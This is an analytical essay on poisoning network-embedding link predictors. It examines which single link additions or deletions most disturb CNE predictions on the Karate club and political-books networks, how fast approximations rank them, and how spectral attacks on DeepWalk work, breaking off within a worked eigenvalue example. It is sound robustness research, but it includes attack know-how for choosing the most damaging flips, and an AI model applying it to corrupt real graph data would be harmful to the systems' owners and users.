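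Chen and colleagues took the idea from virtual adversarial training, a method that Miyato, Maeda and colleagues developed mainly for image classifiers (*Virtual Adversarial Training*, 2017). The method finds the small change to an image that most alters the classifier's output, again measured by KL divergence. Here too the first derivative is zero, so the worst change lies in the direction of greatest curvature. Training then penalises the change in output that this causes. On a standard test of handwritten digits, this reduced the error rate from 1.11% to 0.64%, while training against random changes of the same kind reduced it only to 0.84%.

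An image can change slightly in any direction, but a network has a finite list of possible link flips, so Chen and colleagues can score each flip and sort the list. Miyato and colleagues hold the classifier fixed while they search for the worst change. When a network is poisoned, the model is refitted, so the sensitivity formula needs the Hessian of the embedding. Chen and colleagues used only the search and left the training penalty for later work.

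### A flip is not a small change

Flipping a link adds or removes it entirely, rather than changing its weight slightly. To see how much this matters in the toy example, we can solve exactly for Ann's new position while keeping everyone else's fixed.

| Flip | Movement by the derivative | Actual movement | Sensitivity by the formula | Actual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a link to the stranger at 3 | 1.51 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
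| Delete the link to the friend at 1 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The two flips do the same damage, but the formula scores the addition nine times as high as the deletion. Links also hold nodes in place, and the formula uses the strength of Ann's position before the flip, so it misses how the flip changes that strength. The false link helps to anchor Ann, so Ann moves less than the derivative suggests. Deleting the true link leaves only one friend to hold Ann in place, so Ann moves all the way to that friend.

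The error shrinks quickly for nodes with more links. For a node with ten friends at −1 and ten at 1, the formula predicts that the false link will move it by 0.16, and the actual movement is 0.15. We should therefore expect the formula to be least reliable for nodes with one or two links, which are also the nodes it marks as easy to move.

Kang and colleagues recognised that a small change to a link differs from a whole flip, and they preferred the small change for ExplaiNE. They warn that even one flip can alter the optimisation so much that training arrives at an entirely different embedding, which makes the resulting change in a prediction hard to interpret. Their choice is reasonable for explaining a prediction, but an estimate of how much damage an attacker can do needs to include such jumps, since a real attacker would benefit from them.

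Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) used essentially the same calculation, a gradient multiplied by an inverse Hessian. They report that it still gave meaningful results for an image network that had not finished training. But for a loss function with a kink, the estimates greatly overstated the effect of removing an example until they replaced the function with a smooth version. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that the estimates are generally accurate for linear models, but that in deep networks their accuracy depends strongly on depth, width and regularisation. CNE is far simpler than a deep network and has a smooth objective, but that objective, like a deep network's, can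 have many local optima.

For graph neural networks, the estimate needs an additional term. Heo, Yun and colleagues point out in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) that changing a link affects such a model in two ways. It shifts the weights the model learns, and it changes the paths along which the trained model passes information between nodes. Earlier estimates for these models included only the first effect. CNE has no such paths, because its predictions depend on the network only through the vectors and the prior.

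### Checking the shortcuts against retraining

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of computing the sensitivity. The reference method re-embeds the whole network. A faster method retrains only the vectors of the two nodes whose link has changed and keeps the other vectors fixed. The fastest uses the second-order formula with the diagonal blocks, without retraining. Both shortcuts assume that a flip affects only the predictions that involve one of its two nodes.

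They judged the shortcuts by how well they reproduce the ranking of flips, using normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a score from research on search engines. NDCG divides each item's true value by a discount that grows with its rank in the tested ranking, usually log₂(rank + 1), and adds up the results. It then divides this total by the total for the perfect ranking, so that a perfect ranking scores 1. If three flips have true sensitivities of 4, 2 and 1, a ranking that swaps the first two scores 0.87.

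| Network | Nodes | Average degree | NDCG, retraining two nodes | NDCG, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polbooks | 105 | 8.4 | 0.969 | 0.970 |
| C. elegans (a worm's neurons) | 297 | 14.5 | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| USAir (airports) | 332 | 12.8 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| MP (UK politicians on Twitter) | 567 | 175 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Polblogs | 1,222 | 27.4 | 0.996 | 0.990 |

These scores are high, but even a poor ranking can have a high NDCG. In the example with three flips, the reverse of the right order scores 0.74. Chen and colleagues tested each score against 1,000 random samples and reported a p-value of 0.0 every time, so the rankings are clearly better than chance. They don't report how often a shortcut finds the single worst flip, which a defender might most want to know. NDCG also ignores the size of the estimates, so a formula that doubled every sensitivity would score a perfect 1.

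Chen and colleagues conclude that the effect of a flip is more local in larger networks, but average degree could also explain the pattern. USAir has more nodes than C. elegans but lower scores, and the formula's scores follow average degree slightly better than the number of nodes. That would fit the toy example, in which the approximation improves as Ann gains friends. Five networks are too few to separate the two explanations, and the comparison doesn't include Karate, which has the lowest average degree in the study.

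The difference in speed is enormous:

| Network | Re-embedding, seconds per flip | Retraining two nodes, seconds per flip | Formula, seconds per flip | All flips by re-embedding | All flips by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polbooks | 0.889 | 0.117 | 0.00012 | 81 minutes | 0.7 seconds |
| C. elegans | 2.819 | 0.568 | 0.00045 | 34 hours | 20 seconds |
| USAir | 6.206 | 0.781 | 0.00043 | 3.9 days | 24 seconds |
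| MP | 8.539 | 2.289 | 0.00116 | 16 days | 3 minutes |
| Polblogs | 45.456 | 27.648 | 0.00124 | 392 days | 15 minutes |

The last two columns give the time for one flip multiplied by the number of pairs. Even with only two nodes retrained per flip, a full scan of Polblogs, the largest network, would still take 239 days. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they obtained the reference ranking for Polblogs. They may have run many flips in parallel or tested only some of the pairs.

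An attacker can use the formula as easily as a defender can. In practice, it is probably most useful as a filter, to score every flip in minutes and then re-embed only the few hundred that look worst. On Polblogs, re-embedding 500 flips would take a little over six hours.

### Whether retraining is a reliable reference

Calling re-embedding the ground truth assumes that the change in the predictions comes from the flip, but some of it may come from retraining. Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026), in *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, trained more than 150,000 embeddings with five methods, repeating the training on the same networks with the same settings. Different runs could produce different vectors and predictions, and how much they varied depended on the method and the number of dimensions. More dimensions generally made the results more stable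 for two of the methods, but often did not for two others.

CNE was not among the five methods, and its results on Polbooks suggest that it is more stable than we might expect from theirs. The least harmful flips there have sensitivities of about 0.03, compared with about 17 for the most harmful. If every retraining added a lot of noise, no flip could score so low. But retraining could still occasionally jump to a different optimum, which would give a few flips very high scores. Chen and colleagues don't report retraining the unchanged network several times or repeating the most harmful flips from different starting points, two checks that would help show whether the high scores come from such jumps or from the flips themselves.

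The formula cannot capture such jumps because it describes only the slope of the objective near the optimum that training happened to find. Different links could be sensitive at another optimum.

The derivation also keeps the prior fixed, although the prior comes from the network that the attacker is changing. This hardly matters for a uniform prior. Adding a link to Karate raises it from 78/561 to 79/561, which slightly raises every prediction even if no node moves. A degree prior is more sensitive, because if a member with one friend gains a second, that member's expected number of links doubles, and the prior for every pair that includes the member roughly doubles too. The formula misses this effect, but re-embedding captures it if the prior is recalculated.

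### More than one flip

An attacker allowed several flips can't just take the top of the list, because the best pair of flips may contain neither of the two best single flips. To a first approximation, the changes in each prediction add up, but the sensitivity depends on the squares of the totals. Suppose two flips each raise a certain probability by 0.01. Together they raise it by 0.02, which contributes four times as much to the sensitivity as either flip alone. If one flip raises the probability and the other lowers it by the same amount, the contribution is zero.

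The formula makes it possible to search for such combinations. If scoring a pair of flips took as long as scoring a single flip, scoring every pair on Polbooks would take about half an hour instead of five months. However, Chen and colleagues scored only single flips, and each additional flip moves the network further from the one at which the derivatives hold.

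## Every possible link change tested on the Karate club and political books networks

Chen and colleagues tested every possible flip on Karate and Polbooks, one at a time, by re-embedding the altered network with CNE. This gave a sensitivity s(i, j) for all 561 pairs in Karate and all 5,460 in Polbooks.

Chen and colleagues trained CNE for at most 2,000 iterations and in only two dimensions, so each embedding can be plotted directly. They trained on every link because they wanted the effect of every flip on every prediction. Researchers usually test a link predictor by hiding some links and checking whether the model can find them; Kang and colleagues hid half when they introduced CNE. Because Chen and colleagues hid none, their scores measure how far the predictions move, but not whether the predictions were right before or after a flip.

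### The five highest scores in the karate club

| Rank | Pair | Flip | Sensitivity | Factions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 12 | delete | 12.30 | same |
| 2 | 1 and 32 | delete | 2.52 | different |
| 3 | 20 and 34 | delete | 1.96 | different |
| 4 | 6 and 30 | add | 1.75 | different |
| 5 | 7 and 30 | add | 1.75 | different |

Member 1 is the instructor, Mr. Hi, and member 34 is the president, John A.

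The top-ranked deletion cuts off member 12, whose only friend is Mr. Hi, so Chen and colleagues set it aside as too obvious. Its score of 12.30 can also be ignored on mathematical grounds, because it depends on when training stopped. A node without links is only pushed away from the others, and the model fits the data a little better the farther the node moves, so it has no best position. As the distance grows, the node's predicted link probabilities approach zero, and the KL divergence increases without limit, roughly with the square of the distance.

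Deleting the link between members 1 and 32 gives the highest meaningful score. On the new map, Mr. Hi has moved away from the president's faction. Members 1 and 32 shift a lot relative to the others, as do members near the border between the factions, such as 3 and 10. The whole map has also rotated, which doesn't affect the predictions. Mr. Hi has 16 friends and sits at the centre of his faction, so his position affects many predictions.

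The third-ranked flip deletes the link between member 20 and the president. Member 20's only other friends are Mr. Hi and member 2. Without the president, member 20 has the same friends as members 18 and 22, so nothing in the network would lead the model to place the three differently. Member 14 is also linked to the president, but has four other friends instead of two, all in Mr. Hi's faction. Deleting member 14's link to the president didn't make the top five. This fits the mathematical analysis, in which nodes with few links are easier to move.

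The two additions connect member 30, on the president's side, to members 6 and 7, who belong to a small group attached to the rest of the club only through Mr. Hi. On the original map this group forms a tail that ends at member 17, far from the other faction. Before the flip, 17 and 30 are five steps apart, as far as any two people in the club. Adding a link between 6 and 30 reduces this to two steps, and the tail moves towards the president's faction. Many links between the factions that had a probability of almost zero now have a small but non-negligible one.

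It's a little surprising that member 17 is not in the table. A false link between 17 and 30 would span a greater distance, and member 17 has only two friends to hold it in place, so by the mathematical analysis it should move far. One likely reason is that when members 6 and 7 move, others move with them. Each has four friends, three of them within the tail, whereas 17 is at the end of it. The fast formula from the mathematical analysis would not capture this effect because it assumes that only one node moves at a time.

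### The link between members 1 and 32, worked by hand

*Karate Club* (Hagberg and Bold, 2004) gives the full 34 × 34 matrix of friendships, so before applying any model we can trace how deleting the link between members 1 and 32 changes the network. These members have no friends in common, so the deletion takes them from one step apart to three, for example by way of members 9 and 34.

The link also gives twenty other pairs a common friend. Member 32 is a common friend of Mr. Hi and each of 32's five other friends, and Mr. Hi is a common friend of 32 and each of Mr. Hi's fifteen other friends. Deleting the link takes one common friend away from each of these pairs.

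| Pair | Common friends before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 34 | 4 (9, 14, 20, 32) | 3 |
| 1 and 33 | 3 (3, 9, 32) | 2 |
| 1 and 29 | 2 (3, 32) | 1 |
| 1 and 25 | 1 (32) | 0 |
| 1 and 26 | 1 (32) | 0 |
| 32 and 3 | 3 (1, 29, 33) | 2 |
| 32 and 9 | 3 (1, 33, 34) | 2 |
| 32 and 14 | 2 (1, 34) | 1 |
| 32 and 20 | 2 (1, 34) | 1 |
| 32 and each of 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 11, 12, 13, 18, 22 | 1 (1) | 0 |

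Thirteen of the twenty pairs end up with no common friend. All twenty pairs have one member from each faction, if we assign members to the club they joined, and none are directly linked. CNE doesn't count common friends, but it pulls linked members together, so two members with the same friend tend to end up closer to each other. This effect disappears when they no longer have a friend in common. The count of thirteen is the same in the 77-link version of the network, because the doubtful friendship between 23 and 34 doesn't affect it.

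This explanation is incomplete. Deleting the link between members 1 and 2, both in Mr. Hi's faction, takes a common friend away from 23 pairs and leaves 12 of them with none. Those numbers are about the same as for 1 and 32, yet this flip isn't in the top five. The difference is that members 1 and 2 still share seven friends, who keep them close together on the map, while members 1 and 32 have no friends in common.

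Of the 78 links in Karate, 11 join two people without a common friend: 1–12, 1–32, 2–31, 3–10, 3–28, 3–29, 10–34, 14–34, 20–34, 24–26 and 25–28. All three deletions in the top five are on this list. Three links drawn at random would all be on it about once in 460 tries, but we should discount that figure somewhat because the idea came from looking at the results. The other eight links on the list have sensitivities of 1.75 or less, so lacking a common friend is not enough to make a link highly sensitive. For instance, member 3 has three links on the list and a fourth link to the president's faction, through member 33. Deleting any one of these leaves three others to keep member 3 near the border.

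Chen and colleagues instead say that 1–32 scores higher than other cross-community links because neither of its members has another link across the divide. This is true of Mr. Hi only if member 9 counts as part of his faction, in which case 1–32 is the only link in the network with this property. If we move member 9 to the president's side, the only such link is 2–31, which isn't in the top five.

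The score is 2.52 under both labellings, so an explanation that holds under only one of them can't be the whole reason for it. The absence of common friends doesn't depend on labels, so it is a safer starting point. The check can be repeated in NetworkX, a software library that includes the network with each member's club. NetworkX numbers members from 0, so its node 9 is member 10, who really was on the president's side.

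### The highest and lowest scores in the political books network

For Polbooks, Chen and colleagues report the highest- and lowest-ranked flips. L, N and C stand for liberal, neutral and conservative books.

| Rank | Pair | Flip | Sensitivity | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 and 102 | delete | 16.91 | N–L |
| 2 | 3 and 98 | add | 15.53 | C–L |
| 3 | 3 and 87 | add | 15.42 | C–L |
| 4 | 28 and 33 | add | 14.98 | N–C |
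| 5 | 25 and 98 | add | 14.96 | C–L |
| 6 | 25 and 91 | add | 14.92 | C–L |
| 15 | 7 and 58 | delete | 14.64 | N–C |
| 5,438 | 66 and 75 | add | 0.042 | L–L |
| 5,449 | 30 and 71 | add | 0.039 | L–L |
| 5,451 | 33 and 35 | add | 0.038 | C–C |
| 5,454 | 8 and 47 | add | 0.036 | C–C |
| 5,458 | 37 and 39 | add | 0.035 | C–C |
| 5,459 | 8 and 12 | delete | 0.034 | C–C |
| 5,460 | 72 and 75 | delete | 0.033 | L–L |

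The highest sensitivity score is about 500 times the lowest. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in probability, so the highest-scoring flip moves a typical prediction perhaps 20 times as far as the lowest-scoring one. That is still a large range for flips that all take an attacker the same effort.

All seven flips at the top cross between groups, and all seven at the bottom stay within one group. Chen and colleagues found that books 46 and 102, like members 1 and 32 in the karate club, have no other cross-community links. Books 7 and 58 lie on the border between liberal and conservative books, where many predictions are already uncertain. Each of the five added links at the top involves a book on the far side of its own group, with no links to the opposing group. A false link pulls such a book, and some of its neighbours, towards the middle.

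The least sensitive changes involve pairs of books that are almost at the same point on the map. The two least sensitive deletions also involve books with many links. Books 8 and 12 have 25 each, book 72 has 22 and book 75 has 16, against an average of 8.4. Each has so many other links to books of the same kind that it stays in place when one link is deleted. The number of links seems to matter less for additions, which fits the formula's score of zero for two nodes at the same point.

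Book 33 is in both halves of the table. Of all 5,460 flips, linking it to book 28 is the fourth most disruptive, and linking it to book 35 is among the ten least disruptive. A defender therefore can't protect the network just by listing vulnerable books, because vulnerability depends on the pair.

The five harmless additions in the table are the lowest-scoring additions of all, and they are among the bottom 23 flips. The other 18 must be deletions, although only 8% of pairs have a link to delete. An attacker who deletes links at random will therefore waste some of the budget on flips that have almost no effect, which is a problem for attack rules such as DICE that delete links within a group. But deletions aren't harmless in general, since they take 2 of the top 15 places, slightly more than their 8% share of pairs.

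### Whether group membership explains the pattern

Most possible flips in both networks are cross-community, so the finding that the worst flips are cross-community is weaker than it sounds. In Karate, the two factions have 17 members each if we go by the club they joined, so 289 of the 561 pairs, or 52%, have one member in each faction. In Polbooks, 60% of pairs are cross-community.

The Karate network gives much stronger evidence for deletions than for additions. Only 11 of its 78 links cross between the factions, so two deletions picked at random, leaving out 1–12, would both be cross-community about 2% of the time. Among pairs without a link, 58% are cross-community, so two random additions would both be cross-community about a third of the time. The two additions in the table are also hardly separate evidence, because members 6 and 7 occupy almost the same place in the network.

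In Polbooks, the contrast between the top and bottom of the ranking is more convincing than either end alone. Between 57% and 66% of the unlinked pairs are cross-community, depending on how many of the 441 links join different groups. Five random additions would therefore all be cross-community 6% to 12% of the time, and all be within a group only about 1% of the time. The ranking has both outcomes, one at each end. The additions at the top overlap, since books 3, 25 and 98 appear twice each, so they are weaker evidence than five independent cases.

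The mathematics predicts that distance on the map matters, and group labels are a rough guide to distance. If that's right, linking two books from different communities should have little effect when both are near the border, while linking two distant books of the same political leaning could have a large effect. Chen and colleagues publish only 5 of 561 scores for Karate and 14 of 5,460 for Polbooks, all from the extremes, so we can't check the cases in the middle. A plot of sensitivity against distance, with separate colours for pairs within and across groups, would settle the question using scores they must already have computed.

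### A large change is not necessarily a loss of accuracy

The addition of 6–30 in Karate is probably one of the most harmful flips, because it makes the model assign higher probabilities to links between the factions, nearly all of which don't exist. The other flips at the top of these tables may not be as harmful.

Deleting the link 1–32 has the opposite effect and lowers the predicted probability of links between the factions. Of the 289 pairs between the factions, 278 have no link, so a lower probability is more accurate for most of them. But the 11 real links between the factions, including the deleted one, become harder to find. Whether AUC or average precision rises or falls depends on how these effects balance, which sensitivity doesn't measure. A user looking for hidden contacts between the factions would be worse off, but a user who wanted good predictions on average might not be.

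Sensitivity also includes the flipped pair itself. Deleting a link trains the model to treat it as absent, so the prediction for that pair should change. If the probability of 1–32 fell from 20% to 1%, that pair alone would contribute 0.43, about a sixth of the total of 2.52. Chen and colleagues don't report the total without the flipped pair. Subtracting its contribution would better measure how much a flip disturbs pairs that the attacker didn't touch.

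The highest score in Polbooks, 16.91, is almost seven times the highest usable score in Karate, but it is a sum over almost ten times as many pairs. The average prediction moves less in Polbooks, by 0.0031 per pair compared with 0.0045 in Karate, so the higher total does not show that Polbooks is more fragile.

These averages are small. If every pair in Karate started at 13.9%, the share of pairs with a link, raising them all to 17.4% would produce a total of about 2.5. The change is unlikely to be spread so evenly. If all of it came from the 65 pairs that include member 1 or member 32, the typical change would be more like a fall from 13.9% to 6.2%. In Polbooks, where 8.1% of pairs are linked, an even spread would be a rise from 8.1% to 10.4%. Chen and colleagues describe the changes on the map in words and pictures, without a breakdown by pair, so the actual effect could be anywhere between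 a slight change across the whole network and a large change in a few dozen predictions.

### Two dimensions and one model

People who use CNE for link prediction would rarely choose two dimensions. Kang and colleagues used 8 in their experiments, and 16 for one large network. The choice could matter a great deal here. In two dimensions, if a false link pulls member 6 towards member 30, the two can only meet by moving through or around everyone in between, and many others have to change position. With eight dimensions, members 6 and 30 might move closer along one that hardly affects their distances to anybody else.

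Chen and colleagues also note that some nodes overlap on the two-dimensional map, which they say would stop being a problem with more dimensions. So two dimensions probably exaggerate how far the effects of a single flip spread, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Chen and colleagues also computed sensitivities for Polbooks with eight dimensions to test their fast approximations, but they report only how well the approximations reproduced the ranking. If the flips at the top of the eight-dimensional ranking were also cross-community, and the gap between top and bottom was similar, the number of dimensions would be much less of a concern.

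The case studies also test only one model, CNE. If two node pairs have the same prior, CNE's predictions for them differ only because of their distances in the embedding, so when a group of nodes moves, the predictions for the whole group must shift. A model that scores pairs in another way might respond more to other flips. The two case studies are good evidence about CNE in two dimensions, but they only suggest hypotheses about other settings.

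### How much changes with no attack at all

Training typically starts from random positions and often samples the data at random, so some of the apparent damage from flipping a link may be ordinary variation between runs.

For some embedding methods, this variation is large. In *The Effects of Randomness on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, Schumacher, Wolf and colleagues (2020) trained each of five methods 30 times on each of five real networks, using the same settings every time. They then compared each node's 20 nearest neighbours in the embedding between runs.

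The methods differed widely in how much their embeddings changed between runs. HOPE, which factorises a matrix derived from the network, produced almost the same embedding every time, because its only random element is the starting point of a numerical approximation that nearly always reaches the same answer. GraphSAGE, a graph neural network that samples each node's neighbours at random, produced lists of nearest neighbours in the embedding that had almost nothing in common between two runs. For LINE, node2vec (a close relative of DeepWalk) and SDNE (a neural network that compresses and rebuilds the links), between 20% and 80% of a node's nearest neighbours were the same in two runs, depending largely on the network.

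Well-connected nodes were generally no more stable than others, even though the training data contain more information about them. Only SDNE showed a slight tendency for them to be more stable. A defender who sees a poorly connected node move sharply in the embedding after a suspicious change therefore can't assume that a well-connected one would have stayed in place.

When Schumacher and colleagues trained classifiers on the 2020 embeddings to label nodes, accuracy hardly changed from run to run, but different nodes were mislabeled. With the AdaBoost classifier, fewer than 5% of nodes received the same label from all 30 embeddings in most tests, even though retraining AdaBoost on a single embedding gave almost identical labels. Researchers who compare individual predictions before and after poisoning could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the attack. The risk is lower if they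 report only average accuracy.

However, changes in nearest neighbours can make an embedding look less stable than it is. The angles between a node and its nearest neighbours barely changed between runs, except with GraphSAGE. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that nodes form tight clusters in which tiny movements can reorder the neighbours. CNE's sensitivity depends on the size of the movements, so a method could have only a 20% overlap between neighbour lists and still be insensitive to retraining by this measure.

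Schumacher and colleagues' later study of dimensions, published in 2026, is more directly relevant here because it also measured how much predicted probabilities differ between runs. It covered embeddings with 4 to 4,096 dimensions, again with 30 runs for each setting, and included link prediction on a drug interaction network and a co-author network. It measured the differences in probability with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. The divergence stayed very low throughout, even where the share of yes-or-no predictions that changed between runs rose or fell with the number of dimensions. This is possible because a prediction close to the threshold can flip from yes to no when its probability hardly changes.

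This is mildly reassuring for the CNE results, which also rest on probabilities. The study also found that node2vec and ASNE generally became more stable with more dimensions, which is a bad sign for a two-dimensional embedding. But smaller networks were often more stable than larger ones, which is a better sign for Karate and Polbooks. The smallest network in that comparison had 200 nodes, about twice as many as Polbooks.

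Research on knowledge graphs, where each link has a type such as "is the capital of", suggests how the variation might affect the links a model recommends. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, trained seven models on such graphs, changing only the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. RotatE, which uses distances, had almost the same average score every time on a graph of general facts called FB15k-237. Yet two runs shared an average of only 4.3 of their top ten suggestions for a missing link. For nearly a quarter of the questions, no suggestion appeared in the top ten of all five runs. TransE, which also uses distances, was much steadier, with almost eight out of ten suggestions in common. We therefore can't tell whether CNE is likely to be stable from the fact that it uses distances.

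Méroué and colleagues also varied one source of randomness at a time: the starting positions, the order of the training examples, the choice of false examples to train against, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training. Each source alone produced about as much variation as all of them together. Running the same program with the same seeds on a different graphics processor did too. Using the same random seed before and after a flip may therefore not remove the noise. If minor differences between processors can change the result of training, a flip might also change it, whichever pair is flipped.

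### Separating the effect of a flip from the noise

Chen and colleagues give no baseline from repeated runs, and Kang and colleagues' tests of CNE don't provide one either. Kang and colleagues repeated their tests ten times, but they hid a different set of links each time and reported only the averages. Their algorithm also uses random samples of nodes to save time, so two runs can differ even from the same starting point.

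The very low scores at the bottom of the Polbooks ranking show that some retrainings add little noise, but they don't rule out occasional jumps to a different arrangement of the map. The scores at the top are surprisingly close, with ranks 2 to 15 all between 14.64 and 15.53. Many flips may be about equally disruptive, or they may all push the model into the same alternative arrangement. If they do, an unlucky start might produce that arrangement without any flip.

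However, random jumps would not be expected to favour cross-community flips. The Karate network also allows a check on noise. Members 6 and 7 have the same neighbours except that 6 is friends with 11 and 7 is friends with 5. Chen and colleagues overlook this difference when they explain why the two overlap on the map. Swapping 6 with 7 and 5 with 11 gives exactly the same network, so adding 6–30 and adding 7–30 produce the same network with different names. Any difference between their scores would therefore be mostly noise, and both scores are 1.75. If the two runs started from different random positions, as the rotation of the maps hints, this suggests that CNE's results are repeatable.

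One such pair is weak evidence, but the Karate network has more. Members 15, 16, 19, 21 and 23 all have the same two friends, 33 and 34. Linking Mr. Hi to any of the five gives the same network apart from the names, so the spread of those five scores would give an estimate of the noise without any new training.

A proper control would train CNE many times on the original network and many times on each altered one, with a new random start each time. Let P₁, P₂ and so on be the predictions from runs on the original network, and Q₁, Q₂ and so on those from runs after flipping the pair (i, j). The effect of the flip is then the average difference between the two sets, minus the average difference within the first:

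$$\text{effect}(i,j) = \operatorname*{mean}_{r,\,s} \, KL(P_r \,\|\, Q_s) \; - \; \operatorname*{mean}_{r \neq t} \, KL(P_r \,\|\, P_t) .$$

If a flip does nothing, the two averages should be about equal and the effect close to zero. The test needs fresh runs for the flips at the top of the original ranking, because picking the highest of 5,460 noisy scores favours flips that happened to have a bad run. Some of them will probably score lower the second time.

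CNE allows a second check because it assigns every embedding a likelihood, which measures how well the embedding accounts for the links. One could train from several starts, keep only the embedding with the highest likelihood, and do the same after the flip. Comparing the two embeddings would exclude most cases in which one run got stuck in a worse arrangement. It would measure something slightly different, though, because it leaves out the bad runs that an owner who trains the model only once may get.

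Neither check needs much computing time. At 0.889 seconds per run on Polbooks, 30 runs on the original network and 30 for each of the 100 highest-scoring flips would take about 45 minutes. Running all 5,460 flips 30 times each would take about 40 hours.

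## Optimised attacks on random-walk embeddings

Chen and colleagues measured how far single flips moved CNE's predictions. Other researchers had already studied how much an attacker can reduce accuracy with many flips, mainly on DeepWalk. Such an attacker has to calculate which flips to make, and this is difficult with DeepWalk because it learns from random walks and has no formula for the probability of a link.

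### From random walks to a matrix

*DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) applies skip-gram, a method for learning the meaning of words, to graphs. Skip-gram trains each word's vector to predict the words near it. DeepWalk starts several random walks at every node and feeds them to skip-gram as sentences.

In the karate club, one possible walk visits members 5, 7, 6, 1 and 32. With a window of two steps, skip-gram adjusts the vector of member 6 to predict members 5, 7, 1 and 32 better. Members 6 and 32 aren't friends, but the walk connects them through member 1, Mr. Hi. Deleting the link between 1 and 32 makes this walk impossible. An attacker can't use calculus to work out the effect of the deletion, because a random draw has no derivative.

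Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, found a way around the walks. Earlier research on language had established that skip-gram, when trained with b random false examples for every true one, factorises a matrix. In other words, it looks for vectors whose dot products reproduce the matrix entries. Each entry depends on how often two words occur together compared with chance. Qiu and colleagues proved that, as the walks become infinitely long, these frequencies settle at values that we can compute from the network. DeepWalk then factorises the logarithm of each entry of

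$$M = \frac{\mathrm{vol}}{bT}\left(\sum_{r=1}^{T} P^r\right) D^{-1} \quad \text{where} \quad P = D^{-1}A .$$

D is the diagonal matrix of degrees, vol is the sum of all degrees and T is the window size. P holds the probabilities of a single step, so entry (i, j) of P^r is the probability that a walker who starts at i is at j after r steps. If b is 1, entry (i, j) of M is the average of these probabilities over the window, divided by the probability of finding a walker at j by chance.

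With a window of two in the karate club, a random walk from member 6 is at member 7 after one step with probability 0.25 and after two steps with probability 0.14, an average of 0.195. Dividing this by the chance level of 4/156, or 0.026, gives an entry of 7.6. For members 1 and 32, the average is 0.031 and the chance level is 0.038, so the entry is only 0.81, although the two are friends. Member 1, Mr. Hi, has so many friends that a walk from him seldom goes to member 32.

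Many entries of M are zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so Qiu and colleagues replace every entry below 1 with 1. The logarithm for members 1 and 32 is then zero, the same as for a pair whose entry in M was zero. The link between them is the one CNE is most sensitive to, apart from the one that cuts off member 12, but it would not show up in its own cell. Deleting it would still change other cells, because random walks from Mr. Hi (member 1) would spread over 15 friends instead of 16. DeepWalk may well be sensitive to different flips from CNE.

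The version of LINE that learns from shared neighbours is the special case with a window of one. The entry for members 1 and 32 is then 1.6, and their link does show up in the matrix. node2vec has a similar but more complicated formula, because each step of its walks depends on the previous node as well as the current one.

The proof needs a connected, undirected network whose nodes can't be divided into two sets with links only between the sets. It also assumes enough dimensions to fit every matrix entry separately, while real embeddings have far fewer. It assumes training with random false examples too, whereas the original DeepWalk used a different shortcut. In tests of node labelling, factorising the matrix directly did up to 50% better than DeepWalk and LINE, so the matrix is a good guide to DeepWalk but not an exact copy. Anyone who attacks the matrix still has to check the result on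 embeddings from real walks.

### What the spectrum reveals

The eigenvalues of a network's matrix, together called its spectrum, measure the strength of different patterns in its links. One pattern might be a division into two halves, and another a division into many small groups. For the step matrix P, the eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. Adding up powers of P, as DeepWalk does, filters these eigenvalues. With a window of ten, averaging the powers turns an eigenvalue of 0.9 into 0.59 and one of 0.5 into 0.10. In the Cora citation network of scientific papers, the most negative eigenvalue is −0.971, which becomes −0.013. DeepWalk therefore mostly keeps the broad divisions of a network.

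In *Spectral Dynamics of DeepWalk Embeddings for Dynamic Network Change-Point Detection*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the spectrum to separate real changes from noise. They trained DeepWalk on successive snapshots of a network, rotated the embeddings into alignment and looked for a jump in their average. In their analysis, the chance of detecting a change depends on the size of the change, the number of embedding dimensions, the density of the network and the separation between its eigenvalues. The theory covers random noise, but an attacker could choose edge flips that hardly move the average.

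Bojchevski and Günnemann used the spectrum for attack. The best embedding with K dimensions keeps the K strongest patterns in DeepWalk's matrix and loses the rest. Its loss is therefore

$$L = \sqrt{\sigma_{K+1}^2 + \sigma_{K+2}^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2} ,$$

where the σ are the singular values of the matrix (the absolute values of its eigenvalues, since it is symmetric), from largest to smallest. An attacker who knows them knows the loss after retraining, without sampling a walk or fitting a vector. This removes the inner level of the two-level poisoning problem.

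Computing the spectrum again for every possible flip would still take too long. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore start from the equation Au = λDu, whose eigenvalues λ are those of P, and estimate how each changes when the pair (i, j) flips:

$$\Delta\lambda \approx \Delta w\,\big(2u_i u_j - \lambda(u_i^2 + u_j^2)\big) .$$

Here Δw is 1 for an added link and −1 for a deleted one. The eigenvector u has one entry per node and is scaled so that the squared entries, each multiplied by its node's degree, add up to 1.

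Four nodes in a row, 1–2–3–4, are enough to try this out. (A row breaks one condition of the proof for DeepWalk, but the eigenvalue formula doesn't need it.) The eigenvalues are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. The eigenvector for 0.5 is (1, ½, −½, −1)/√3, which is positive on the left half of the row and negative on the right, so this eigenvalue measures the split between the halves. For nodes 2 and 3, the product u₂u₃ is −1/12 and each square is 1/12. Deleting the link between them gives

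$$\Delta\lambda \approx -\left(2\cdot\left(-\tfrac{1}{12}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{12}\right) = \tfrac{1}{4} .$$

The estimate is 0.75, but the true value is 1 because the two halves are now disconnected. The formula gives the right direction of change but underestimates its size, as expected when one flip removes a third of all the links.

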